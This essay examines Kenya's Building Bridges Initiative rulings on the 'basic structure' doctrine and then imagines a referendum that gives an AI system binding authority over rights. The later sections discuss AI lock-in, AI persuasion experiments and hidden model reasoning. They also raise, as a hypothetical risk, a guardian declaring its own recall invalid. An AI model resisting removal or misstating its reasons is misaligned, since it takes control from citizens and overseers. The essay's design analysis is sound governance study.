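Kenya's 2010 constitution lets a million registered voters propose an amendment and a simple majority adopt it in a referendum. On paper, this combines the Swiss right to force a vote with something close to Ireland's majority rule. But in 2021 two courts held that a referendum was not enough to change the most important parts of the constitution. The judges said they were protecting the choice the people had made in 2010.

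### The making of the 2010 constitution

Kenya became independent in 1963 with a constitution that limited presidential power, but passed 26 amendments to it between 1964 and 1991. As the High Court of Kenya recounted in *Ndii & others v Attorney General & others* (2021), these amendments removed most of the democratic protections and made the country a one-party state for almost a decade. When campaigners demanded that the people write a new constitution, President Daniel arap Moi asked what "Wanjiku" knew about constitutions. Wanjiku, a common name for women, has stood for the ordinary Kenyan ever since.

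A review commission held hearings in all 210 constituencies and received more than 35,000 submissions. In 2003 and 2004 a conference of over 600 delegates debated the commission's draft. The delegates included every member of parliament and 210 district representatives elected by local councils. As the conference was finishing, the High Court ruled that any new constitution would need a referendum. The government then altered the draft to leave more power with the president, and in 2005 voters rejected the altered version by 58 per cent to 42.

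After the disputed election of 2007, violence killed more than 1,100 people and displaced more than 600,000. The rival leaders agreed to share power and restart constitutional reform. A committee of experts worked from the earlier drafts and collected another 26,451 submissions. A committee of politicians then negotiated the disputed points, and parliament approved the text. On 4 August 2010, 68.55 per cent of voters accepted it on a turnout of about 72 per cent. The majority was larger than the Irish constitution won in 1937, and Kenya had consulted the public far more than Ireland had.

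Article 2 of the constitution voids any law that conflicts with it, and Article 165 explicitly lets the High Court decide whether a law does. But as in Ireland, voters had to accept or reject the whole document and could not vote on the judges' power by itself. Much of the campaign concerned abortion, land and Muslim family courts.

The voters also approved rules for changing the constitution. Article 255 lists ten matters that can change only by referendum, including the supremacy of the constitution, the bill of rights and the independence of the judiciary. A simple majority of those voting is enough if turnout reaches a fifth of registered voters in each of at least half of the counties. Parliament can amend the rest by a two-thirds majority in each house. Citizens can also propose an amendment by collecting a million signatures, but it needs the approval of most of the 47 county assemblies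 before it goes to parliament. If parliament then rejects it, it goes to a referendum.

### The Building Bridges cases

In 2017 the Supreme Court annulled President Uhuru Kenyatta's re-election because of irregularities, and his rival Raila Odinga boycotted the repeat election. The two men reconciled in March 2018, and Kenyatta appointed a task force and later a steering committee. Their work, known as the Building Bridges Initiative (BBI), led to a bill with 74 constitutional amendments, including ones to create the office of prime minister and add 70 constituencies. Its supporters presented it as a popular initiative and collected the required signatures. Most county assemblies and both houses of parliament approved it, but in May 2021 five High Court judges stopped it before the public could vote.

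The judges found that President Kenyatta was the bill's real promoter. They held that the popular initiative belongs to private citizens, who cannot introduce bills in parliament as politicians can. A president also has a part in calling the referendum, and so would have a conflict of interest if he promoted the initiative. Kenyatta could still have proposed the amendments through parliament.

Their most ambitious ruling was that the constitution has a "basic structure" which the ordinary rules for amendment cannot alter. To change it, Kenyans would have to go through the following steps in order:

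1. Civic education gives people the information they need to take part.
2. The public contributes ideas and opinions.
3. An assembly elected for the purpose debates the proposals.
4. Voters accept or reject the result in a referendum.

The government appealed. In August 2021 seven judges of the Court of Appeal each wrote a separate opinion, 1,089 pages in all, according to *BBI Appeal* (2021). Their final orders, which Nation.Africa's *BBI* reproduces, upheld most of the High Court's decision, but only four of the seven endorsed the four steps.

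The Supreme Court rejected the basic structure doctrine on 31 March 2022. Even so, Omwanza Ombati reports in the *Nairobi Law Monthly*, it held that a president cannot start a popular initiative. It also struck down the schedule that dealt with the new constituencies, because the public had not had a proper chance to comment on it. The initiative therefore failed in all three courts, but not for all the same reasons:

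| Question | High Court | Court of Appeal | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does changing the basic structure require the four steps? | Yes | Yes, by 4 to 3 | No |
| Can a president start a popular initiative? | No | No | No |
| Was the schedule on constituencies valid? | No | No | No |
| Must each amendment be a separate referendum question? | Yes | No, by 4 to 3 | Too early to decide |

Six of the seven Supreme Court judges voted to reject the doctrine, but their opinions preserved part of it. Five distinguished amending a constitution from repealing it, and three of those five thought courts could intervene if someone disguised a repeal as an amendment. The judges split three to three on whether such a case would require the four steps, with Chief Justice Martha Koome expressing no opinion. A later court could therefore return to the question.

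### Limits that delegates may not remove

The best-known version of the basic structure doctrine comes from India. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court of India held by seven votes to six that parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its essential features. No clause said so. The argument for the doctrine relies on the difference between the people and those who act for them:

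1. The people made the constitution by using their constituent power.
2. The constitution gave parliament a power to amend it, so parliament amends it as the people's delegate.
3. A delegate who may amend a document may not replace it with another.
4. So if an amendment would in effect replace the constitution, it needs the people's own approval.

Similarly, if a club let its secretary revise the rulebook and she used that power to make herself the owner of the clubhouse, the members could fairly say she had gone beyond revising it. The doctrine also gives defenders of courts an answer to Waldron's example of the dictator, because a parliament could not use its amendment power to abolish elections, however large its majority.

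Kenya's government replied that the argument did not apply to Kenya, where the people themselves have the final say on the ten protected matters. Voters in a referendum are the club's members, so they do not seem to be anyone's delegates.

The High Court answered by dividing the people's power in two. Kenyans use "primary" constituent power when they make or fundamentally change a constitution through all four steps. In an ordinary referendum on an amendment, they use a "secondary" power, which follows a shorter process and cannot change the basic structure. The same people may vote in both cases, and a simple majority may decide both, but the primary vote has more authority because of the education, consultation and debate that come before it.

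Some judges on the Court of Appeal thought the bill showed why this mattered. *Constitutional Amendment and Dismemberment in Kenya* notes that the bill touched virtually every major part of the constitution, and quotes Justice Patrick Kiage's description of it as "effectively dismembering the constitution". *BBI Appeal* explains that Kiage also argued that people who want to replace a constitution have to go outside it, because its amendment rules are only for changing it.

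Kenya's history gives this argument some force. Politicians had once dismantled a constitution by amending it, and in 2021 two former rivals both backed the bill. But the amendments of 1964 to 1991 did not need a referendum, a safeguard the 2010 constitution added. Most of the Supreme Court judges thought that the stricter rule for the ten protected matters was itself the framers' remedy for excessive amendment and left no gap for judges to fill.

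### Who decides when the people have spoken

The government's lawyers warned of a "legal theocracy" in which judges made themselves the "conscience of the people". If judges may say that a referendum does not express the people's real will, they can overrule voters while claiming to act for them. The Irish Supreme Court refused that power when it deferred to the voters in 1995.

The High Court admitted that no clause expressly makes any part of the constitution unamendable. It inferred a limit on amendment from the text as a whole and from the history of how Kenyans made it. But the text voters approved in 2010 allows a referendum to change even "the supremacy of this Constitution", and that rule is much better evidence of what they accepted than a theory that wasn't on the ballot paper. About 31 per cent voted no. They could at least expect to reverse their defeat later under the published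 rules, and the High Court's doctrine would have made those rules harder to meet without consulting the voters.

The judges also said Kenyans had rejected the draft in the 2005 vote because it came from a deal among politicians and not from proper public participation. Many voters may well have thought so, but the vote was also a contest between parties, since Odinga led the campaign against the draft and President Mwai Kibaki's government supported it. The result is therefore as hard for judges to interpret as Ackerman's American elections.

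A more exact text leaves judges less to interpret. In August 2026 the High Court ruled that the electoral commission had set the wrong date for the next general election. According to allAfrica's *Kenya High Court Declares 2027 Election Date Unconstitutional* (2026), the judges said the framers had deliberately fixed the schedule so that presidents could no longer control it. They too appealed to the framers' intentions, and people can dispute their reading, but the constitution does name a Tuesday in August, while the phrase "basic structure" appears nowhere in it.

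The High Court also did not give a full list of what the constitution's basic structure protects. It said that Kenyans could use ordinary amendment to change the number of constituencies, but not the principles for drawing their boundaries. It also said that they could reword the clause on international law, but not change its core meaning. Judges would decide other cases as they arose. Supporters of an amendment might therefore collect signatures, persuade the counties and win a referendum, and only then learn that the change required an elected assembly.

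Suppose a Kenyan wants to take away the courts' power to strike down laws. The constitution's text lets her do this by winning a referendum, but under the High Court's doctrine she would probably need all four steps, because the design of the judiciary belongs to the basic structure. The constitution doesn't require anyone to call the assembly, and the judges whose power was at stake would decide whether the civic education had been good enough. Kis defended courts on the condition that the community can overrule them, and this arrangement nearly removes that control.

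Voters can also protect a constitution, as they did in 2005 when they rejected a draft the government wanted. The High Court thought a lawsuit was still necessary, since persuading the public doesn't settle a legal dispute. That is true, but it doesn't show that the public would have chosen badly in 2021. A more practical defence of the lawsuit is that Kenyatta and Odinga were by then on the same side, which made it harder to campaign effectively for a no vote. International IDEA's *The constitutional regulation of the power of courts to review constitutional amendments* notes that judges who review amendments may do too little as easily as too much, particularly where one political group is dominant. Courts may therefore be reluctant to intervene when their protection is most needed.

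### What a vote needs before it counts as the people's choice

The High Court's four steps are a useful test of a founding vote, even if the court was wrong to make them compulsory. Kenya's own founding only partly passes. The Kenya Human Rights Commission found that civic education before the 2010 referendum was sporadic, that there were too few copies in Kiswahili, and that people in areas such as Turkana and Samburu never engaged meaningfully. Kenyans also did not elect an assembly to debate the final text. The conference of 2003 and 2004 came closest, but it debated an earlier draft.

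If the court applies the standard strictly, the 2010 constitution fails it, and so do the clauses that gave the judges their powers. If the court applies it loosely enough for that constitution to pass, a well-run referendum on an amendment might pass too. The judges could answer that twenty years of argument made up for the weaknesses of the final months. But then the test would be how thoroughly the public has considered a question, and an electorate might consider one thoroughly without following four fixed steps.

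The steering committee put the Building Bridges bill online in English and collected signatures without distributing printed copies or a Kiswahili version. Someone who signs a text she cannot read has not endorsed what it says. It is much harder to say how well voters must understand a text, because most people rely partly on parties, churches and friends. A court can check whether a translation exists without judging anyone's competence. If it asks whether voters really understood the text, it starts to show them the disrespect that Waldron sees in judicial review.

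The High Court also required nationwide voter registration before any referendum, so that people who had recently turned 18 could vote. Kenya's population is young, and nobody under 34 in August 2026 was old enough to vote in the 2010 referendum. An out-of-date register would have excluded some of the citizens with the best claim to a fresh vote.

The no vote in 2005 left the old constitution in force, and a new draft followed five years later. A second no vote in 2010 would have kept a discredited system in place soon after a violent crisis. Some people probably voted yes because anything seemed better than that, so their votes are little evidence of whether they wanted judges to have the last word. New Zealand gave voters better alternatives when it changed its electoral system. In 1992 they said whether they wanted a change and which of four systems they preferred, and in 1993 they chose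 between the most popular of the four and the existing one. A country deciding about judicial review could similarly let voters choose among a court with the last word, a court whose rulings parliament could override, and no judicial review.

The 35,000 submissions show that many Kenyans wanted to be heard, but people can send an opinion to a commission without answering those who disagree. An elected assembly makes its members answer them in public, though politicians can dominate it. A vote can also be prepared by a body like Ireland's assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, but that would not have met the High Court's requirement of election. In *The BBI Judgment*, the legal scholar Silvia Suteu warns against assuming that a constitution made with public participation must itself be participatory, or must reject unamendable clauses. People can debate a constitution for years and still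 decide that it should be simple to amend.

A single vote on a package can pass proposals that most people oppose. Suppose 100 people vote on three amendments, which would create a prime minister, add constituencies and give the counties more money. Twenty badly want the first and mildly dislike the others. Another twenty feel that way about the second, and twenty more about the third. The remaining forty oppose all three. The amendments would pass by 60 to 40 as a package, but each would lose by 80 to 20 in a separate vote. The Building Bridges bill would have put 74 amendments to the voters in a single vote if the High Court had not objected.

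If every provision were put to a separate vote, voters might accept a stronger president only because they expected a stronger court to restrain him, and then find that they had approved the president and rejected the court. Few people could also give careful answers to 74 questions. Switzerland's rule that a proposed amendment must keep to one subject is a sensible compromise, because it keeps connected provisions together. The ratification reply most needs a separate question on who has the last word on rights.

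None of these conditions has to give judges much discretion. A statute could specify which languages the text must appear in, how long people have to study it and how to group the questions. Judges would then enforce fairly exact instructions, like the friend who kept the mother's money until Monday. The High Court complained that Kenya had no adequate law of this kind.

Kenya's parliament has since taken up a referendum bill that would bar legal challenges to proposals still at the preparatory stage, according to Africa Intelligence's *Referendum bill faces backlash over tightened access to legal review* (2026). Under such a rule in 2021, Kenyans might have voted on the 74 amendments before any judge ruled on them. They could have rejected the package themselves, as they had in 2005. But if they had approved it, people who objected to the English-only text or the single question could have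 gone to court only afterwards, and the judges would have had to consider annulling a vote by millions.

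## An imagined referendum on giving an AI system the last word on rights

Suppose the flag-burning country holds a referendum on giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system the last word on whether statutes violate the bill of rights. The process would satisfy even Kenya's High Court. An elected assembly drafts the proposal, people debate it for a year in every language they speak, and it appears on the ballot paper by itself. Turnout is high, and 65 per cent vote yes.

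From then on, anyone who thinks a statute violates her rights can complain to the AI guardian, which publishes a ruling with reasons. The guardian has the same power over statutes that strong judicial review gives to courts. When it strikes down the ban on flag burning, the citizen who supported the ban loses her say just as she did when five judges struck it down.

No country has held such a referendum. Waldron, Kis and Charles wrote about human judges, so applying their arguments to a machine goes beyond what they claimed. The case is still useful, even to someone who never expects it to happen, because it keeps the popular vote but replaces the court with an AI system.

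### Permanent, hard to remove or easy to remove

The assembly could offer voters an irrevocable guardian, which nobody could constitutionally remove. It could let two-thirds of voters remove the guardian in a later referendum. Or it could make the guardian's authority lapse after 19 years, the term Jefferson proposed, unless a simple majority renews it. In this last version, 100,000 citizens could also force a recall vote at any time, decided by a simple majority.

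If the same people voted again, the 35 per cent who opposed the guardian would have very different chances of getting rid of it:

| Version | Votes needed to remove the guardian | Share of yes voters the opponents must win over |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable | No number is enough | Winning them all would not help |
| Removable by supermajority | Two-thirds | 49 per cent |
| Renewable, with recall | More than half | Just over 23 per cent |

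The irrevocable guardian is the easiest to judge. The country chose it democratically, but the arrangement isn't democratic, for the reason Waldron gave about the elected dictator. It binds everyone who comes later, and the majority cannot tell the 35 per cent that they may win next time, because the decision can't be reopened.

The ratification reply also counts against this version. It relies on the people's right to choose their form of government. The people living thirty years later have that right too, so they are entitled to abolish the guardian that the first voters created. Ferrara would say that the generations share this power, but if they do, no single generation is entitled to use all of it.

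A guardian that two-thirds of voters can remove is close to a familiar constitutional court, and its rulings are no more democratic. People who come of age later can vote to remove it, but the two-thirds requirement puts them at a disadvantage. The majority can tell its opponents that they may win next time, but only with more votes than it needed.

The renewable version treats later citizens much better. A person who turns 18 the day after the referendum is sure of a vote by the time she is 37, and she can help force one sooner. The majority offers its opponents the same terms it had. She still has no vote on flag burning when the guardian rules on it, so the ruling is not democratic in the way an act of parliament is. But she and her fellow citizens decide, with equal votes, whether the guardian keeps making such rulings.

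Jefferson based his 19 years on eighteenth-century death rates. If everyone now came of age at 18 and died at 80, it would take 31 years to replace half of the adults. But if yes and no voters died at the same rate, the original yes voters would fall below half of the adult population after about 14 years. Nineteen years is a reasonable compromise between 14 and 31.

But recall is a crude form of control, because a citizen who objects only to the flag ruling would also have to vote against the guardian's rulings on torture and privacy. Irish voters can reverse a single ruling and keep their court. The renewable version would be a better answer to the citizen if a simple majority could likewise reverse one ruling and keep the guardian.

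### What the voters would be approving

People who vote for a court know roughly what a judge is. A vote for an AI guardian might approve a written set of principles, a particular AI model, the company that makes the model, or whatever models the company makes later.

An AI model of this kind consists of billions of numbers, which developers adjust through training until the system responds as they intend. They can write principles and train a model to follow them, but a country that approves the principles has not thereby approved the model's behaviour.

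In 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried letting members of the public write the principles. The experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, was run with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. About 1,000 American adults took part online, submitting 1,127 statements proposing rules for an AI system and casting 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a small model on the principles that had won broad support. In tests, this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

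The participants decided which statements they agreed with, but Anthropic kept final authority. Its researchers merged and discarded statements, adapted the rest for training, and did not have to use the result in any product. The company later added one principle on disability rights from the experiment to those it used for Claude.

The researchers also left out statements that divided the participants, including some on whether individual liberty or the common good should come first. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but disputes over flag burning reach a guardian because people rank those values differently. A text limited to what people agree on would leave the guardian to settle such disputes on its own.

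Even a complete text would not settle how a model behaves. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns in it that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match that vision. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), which analyses 300,000 conversations, says that each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to training its character. Two guardians trained on the same bill of rights could therefore rule differently on flags. A country with two official languages would also need to check that its guardian ruled the same way in both.

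Voters could avoid some of this by approving one model and forbidding anyone to change it. Before the referendum, an independent body could put several hundred disputed cases to the model and publish its answers. Voters would then know how it would rule on flag burning, racist insults and abortion. No electorate has known this about its future judges. In those cases the model would resemble the crew that tied Ulysses to the mast much more closely than a court does, because it would be carrying out decisions that the voters had seen.

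Hardly anyone would agree with all of those decisions. If a voter has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing with each of 20 answers, and the chances are independent, she has less than one chance in a thousand of agreeing with all of them. A yes vote would mean only that she found the answers acceptable on the whole. If most people like the model's answer on flags, parliament can enact it. The guardian mainly makes that answer harder for a later majority to change.

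This would make a fixed guardian more confining than a court. In 1923 the US Supreme Court struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C., but it abandoned that view in 1937. A guardian that permanently held the views of the Court's 1923 majority would still be striking down minimum wage laws today.

The sample cases would also have to be a good guide to cases nobody had tested. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team finds that alignment training, which developers use to make a model behave as they intend, often carries over badly to new situations. The team also finds that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affect it only in narrow settings. So a guardian might give sensible answers about flags, marches and newspapers, and then a very strange one about a technology invented after the referendum.

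The country could let the maker update the guardian to correct such mistakes, but this would revive the objection from independent judgment. Anthropic accepts that no document can anticipate every value that will matter, so it tries to give Claude "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". That may be a good way to build an assistant, but voters who empowered such a guardian would be giving it much the same instruction as the drinker who tells a friend to keep her from doing anything unreasonable.

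An update could also change how the guardian rules on every right at once, whereas replacing one of nine judges leaves the other eight in place. Parliament could run the public tests again and approve each new version before it took effect. But if parliament can reject any version whose answers it dislikes, it regains much of the power over rights that the referendum took away, and if it can't, the maker has that power.

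Albania introduced a chatbot called Diella in January 2025 to help people use government services online. In September, its prime minister, Edi Rama, made Diella a minister with responsibility for public contracts. Albania held no referendum on the appointment. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), a national agency had built the chatbot with technology from the American companies Microsoft and OpenAI.

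A year after the appointment, that agency was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Rama defended the project at the United Nations the same month. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports him saying that Albania created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

The allegations are about the agency, and the difficulty is clear even if they are never proved. The people who build and run a machine might take bribes even though the machine does not, so a vote for a guardian is partly a vote to trust those people. Albanians can at least hold Rama responsible for Diella at an election, but in the imagined country, the people who maintain the guardian might work for a foreign company that voters there cannot remove.

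### A guardian that never retires

An irrevocable guardian might last far longer than any constitution has. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider what would become possible with artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that it would allow people to build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions of years:

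1. Written laws preserve words, but people could preserve a whole AI system and ask it how its values apply to a new situation. Error correction and copies in many places would protect it from damage.
2. AI systems could do all of the institution's work, so it would not depend on people whose aims differ from its own.
3. If the systems' values began to drift as they learned, the institution could start up an original copy, inform it about the new situation and follow its judgment.
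4. An institution with enough economic and military power could stop anyone from disrupting it.

They think an institution could preserve the principle that future decisions should be made democratically, among other values. They regard this kind of stability as dangerous if people choose the wrong values, but possibly important for preserving liberal democracy. They argue that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that somebody will find a reliable way to give AI systems the intended values, which nobody has yet done. For the longest periods, they also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers support the institution.

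Consulting an original copy would matter even for a guardian that only publishes rulings in one country, because it would close off one of the main ways in which courts change. Judges die or retire, and their successors grew up later and often think differently. Later generations therefore have some influence over what a constitution means, even if they never amend it. If the country consulted the original copy a century after the referendum, the copy could take account of new facts. But if its values stayed fixed, a hundred years of argument about what free speech is for could not change its answer to that question.

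Courts also depend on other people to carry out their rulings. Hamilton offered as reassurance in *Federalist* No. 78 that judges control neither the army nor the treasury. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used state troops to keep nine Black pupils out of a school in Little Rock that a federal court had ordered to admit them. They could attend regularly only after President Eisenhower sent soldiers. This dependence nearly deprived the pupils of their rights, but it also protects people, because a court that ordered something monstrous would need clerks, police officers and soldiers to go along with it.

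Suppose engineers connect the guardian to the government's computers, so that its rulings automatically block the fines, payments and licences that a statute requires. A governor like the one in Arkansas could not defy its rulings, but a decent official who thought one of them was a disaster could not defy it either.

If the guardian neither retires nor needs officials to obey it, the formal rule for removing it must provide all the control that retirement and disobedience provide over courts. A two-thirds rule that is tolerable for a court might therefore be too strict for the guardian.

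Even a simple-majority rule for recall could fail. Kenyan judges decided whether the public had followed the right steps for changing the constitution. A guardian with that power could declare its own recall invalid, perhaps by arguing that its removal would leave minorities unprotected. The renewable version would need to put recall votes outside the guardian's authority and ensure that human officials could disconnect the guardian without its cooperation.

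The country would also need people who could still do the guardian's job. If no lawyer had argued a constitutional case before a human being for 19 years, and parliament had stopped considering rights because the guardian always did, voters might renew a guardian they disliked because they had no good replacement. Parliament could reduce this risk by keeping a committee that publishes its own opinion on every important case.

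### AI persuasion in the campaign

During the year of debate, many voters would discuss the proposal with AI systems. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants to test how well such systems change people's minds. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with either an AI system or a person, each arguing for the proposal, and rated their agreement again.

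The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win cash prizes. The AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers also did worse than AI, both at changing opinions and at raising money for a charity their firm had worked for.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner was making things up.

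The experiments also suggest that a large majority, such as 65 per cent, is not enough to show a settled conviction. Suppose that only 45 per cent of voters favoured the guardian at the start of the year. To reach 65 per cent, its supporters had to win over about 36 per cent of their opponents. In the experiments, 48 per cent of those who initially opposed a proposal supported it after a single conversation with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after a conversation with a human persuader. These rates may not carry over to a real campaign, because the participants had volunteered for paid surveys and voters would hear from both sides.

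Not all of this persuasion would be harmful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. A voter who changes her mind because she has learned something true and relevant chooses as freely as one who has read a good pamphlet. But she may not be able to tell when the AI's claims are false.

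A long debate gives some protection against AI persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation early in the year would have little influence on the result, but one in the last week might have a lot. The country could hold a second referendum ten months after the first and create the guardian only if voters approved it both times. That would filter out opinions that soon fade, though not opinions that voters' chatbots reinforce every week. Requiring two wins would also favour the opponents somewhat.

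Giving both campaigns equal access to AI would not be enough to make the contest fair. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive systems could favor one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for. In this referendum, one of those companies might hope to build the guardian. It would be campaigning for its own power through a product that many voters also use to check the campaigns' claims.

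The assembly could bar that company from campaigning and require every widely used model to give equally strong arguments for both sides when asked. Independent testers could check this before the campaign began. Labelling messages as AI-generated would probably achieve less, because researchers have not found that it makes them less persuasive.

### The guardian compared with nine judges

If the country takes these precautions and chooses the renewable version, the guardian's defenders can argue that it is at least as legitimate as many constitutional courts. A simple majority of citizens can remove it, while two-thirds of the House and 66 senators were not enough to overturn the American rulings on flag burning. Kis asked only that a community be able to overrule its court, even if with some difficulty, so citizens have more control over the guardian than he required. If the model is fixed,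 voters have also seen how it decides hundreds of cases, whereas people who approve a court don't know who its judges will be in thirty years.

Officials could also test the guardian's fairness. Charles wanted a court's ruling to stay the same if the two litigants changed sides. Officials could give the guardian the flag case a thousand times, changing only whether the protester was left-wing or right-wing, and publish the results. This test would not work on a judge, who would remember the first hearing. People who disagree about flag burning could still agree that a guardian which treated the two protesters differently was unreliable. Kis thinks a divided community can use this kind of evidence about procedures.

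Kis also worried that judges who face removal will give in to public opinion. In 2010 Iowa's voters removed three state supreme court justices who had ruled in favour of same-sex marriage the year before, which gave other judges a reason to be more cautious. An AI guardian that stayed fixed would not soften its rulings as a recall vote approached. But if its maker could update the model, the company might soften the rulings to keep its contract.

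Replacing the judges would also remove an inequality, because the nine judges would no longer have more say than the other 91 people in the hall. Waldron would still object that it is not enough for citizens to be equal if none of them has a say. But the people who train the guardian may also keep considerable influence, which is harder to see and argue with than a judge's vote.

The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks it should not matter how an AI judge reaches its decisions. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argued that we should be willing to let an AI decide cases if its written opinions persuade a panel of experts as well as those of good human judges do. The test is appealing because we usually evaluate human judges by their opinions too. But the persuasion experiments make it less reassuring than it was in 2019. Legal experts may be better than survey participants at noticing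 false claims, but a system that persuades people whether or not it is right could pass without being a good judge.

The guardian's opinions might not explain its rulings either. Lindsey reports growing concern that as models become more capable, they do more of their reasoning without writing it out. A recent Claude model, for example, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. The guardian could write a clear, learned and well-argued opinion on the flag law that has little to do with why it struck the law down. Judges sometimes conceal their reasons too, but their colleagues hear them argue and can publish a dissent.

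Running nine copies of the guardian and following the majority would not reproduce that safeguard, because identical copies all make the same mistakes, and Condorcet's jury theorem requires independent judgment. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a majority vote among AI systems with slightly different backgrounds, but as a remedy for random drift in the systems' values, not for errors that all of them share. Guardians from nine different makers would be more independent, unless the makers had trained them on much the same material.

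Judges are also citizens who have to live under their own rulings. The citizen who lost her say on the flag law can see each judge as someone who faced the same question and answered it differently. She objects that the judge's answer counted for more than hers. Under a guardian, she would object that the country no longer treats the question as its own members' to answer. People could reasonably disagree about which is worse. Someone who has lost to the same five judges for years might resent losing to a machine less, because it is nobody's social superior.

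Some governments would rule out the guardian even if voters wanted it. In a November 2026 statement called *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. An irrevocable guardian would break such an agreement. The renewable guardian might comply if control means the power to remove or overrule an authority, as Kis uses the word, but it would not comply if people had to approve each of its decisions.

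The country could meet that stricter standard by making the guardian's rulings advisory. The guardian would publish its opinion of the flag law, parliament would have to answer it in public, and the citizen would keep her equal say through the representatives she helps to elect. This would preserve the guardian's speed, its consistency and the public tests of its fairness, but it would give up protection for people whose rights a majority is determined to ignore. That is a serious loss if the guardian is reliable. But this argument for binding rulings depends on the quality of the guardian's judgment, which the 65 per cent could not improve by voting for it.
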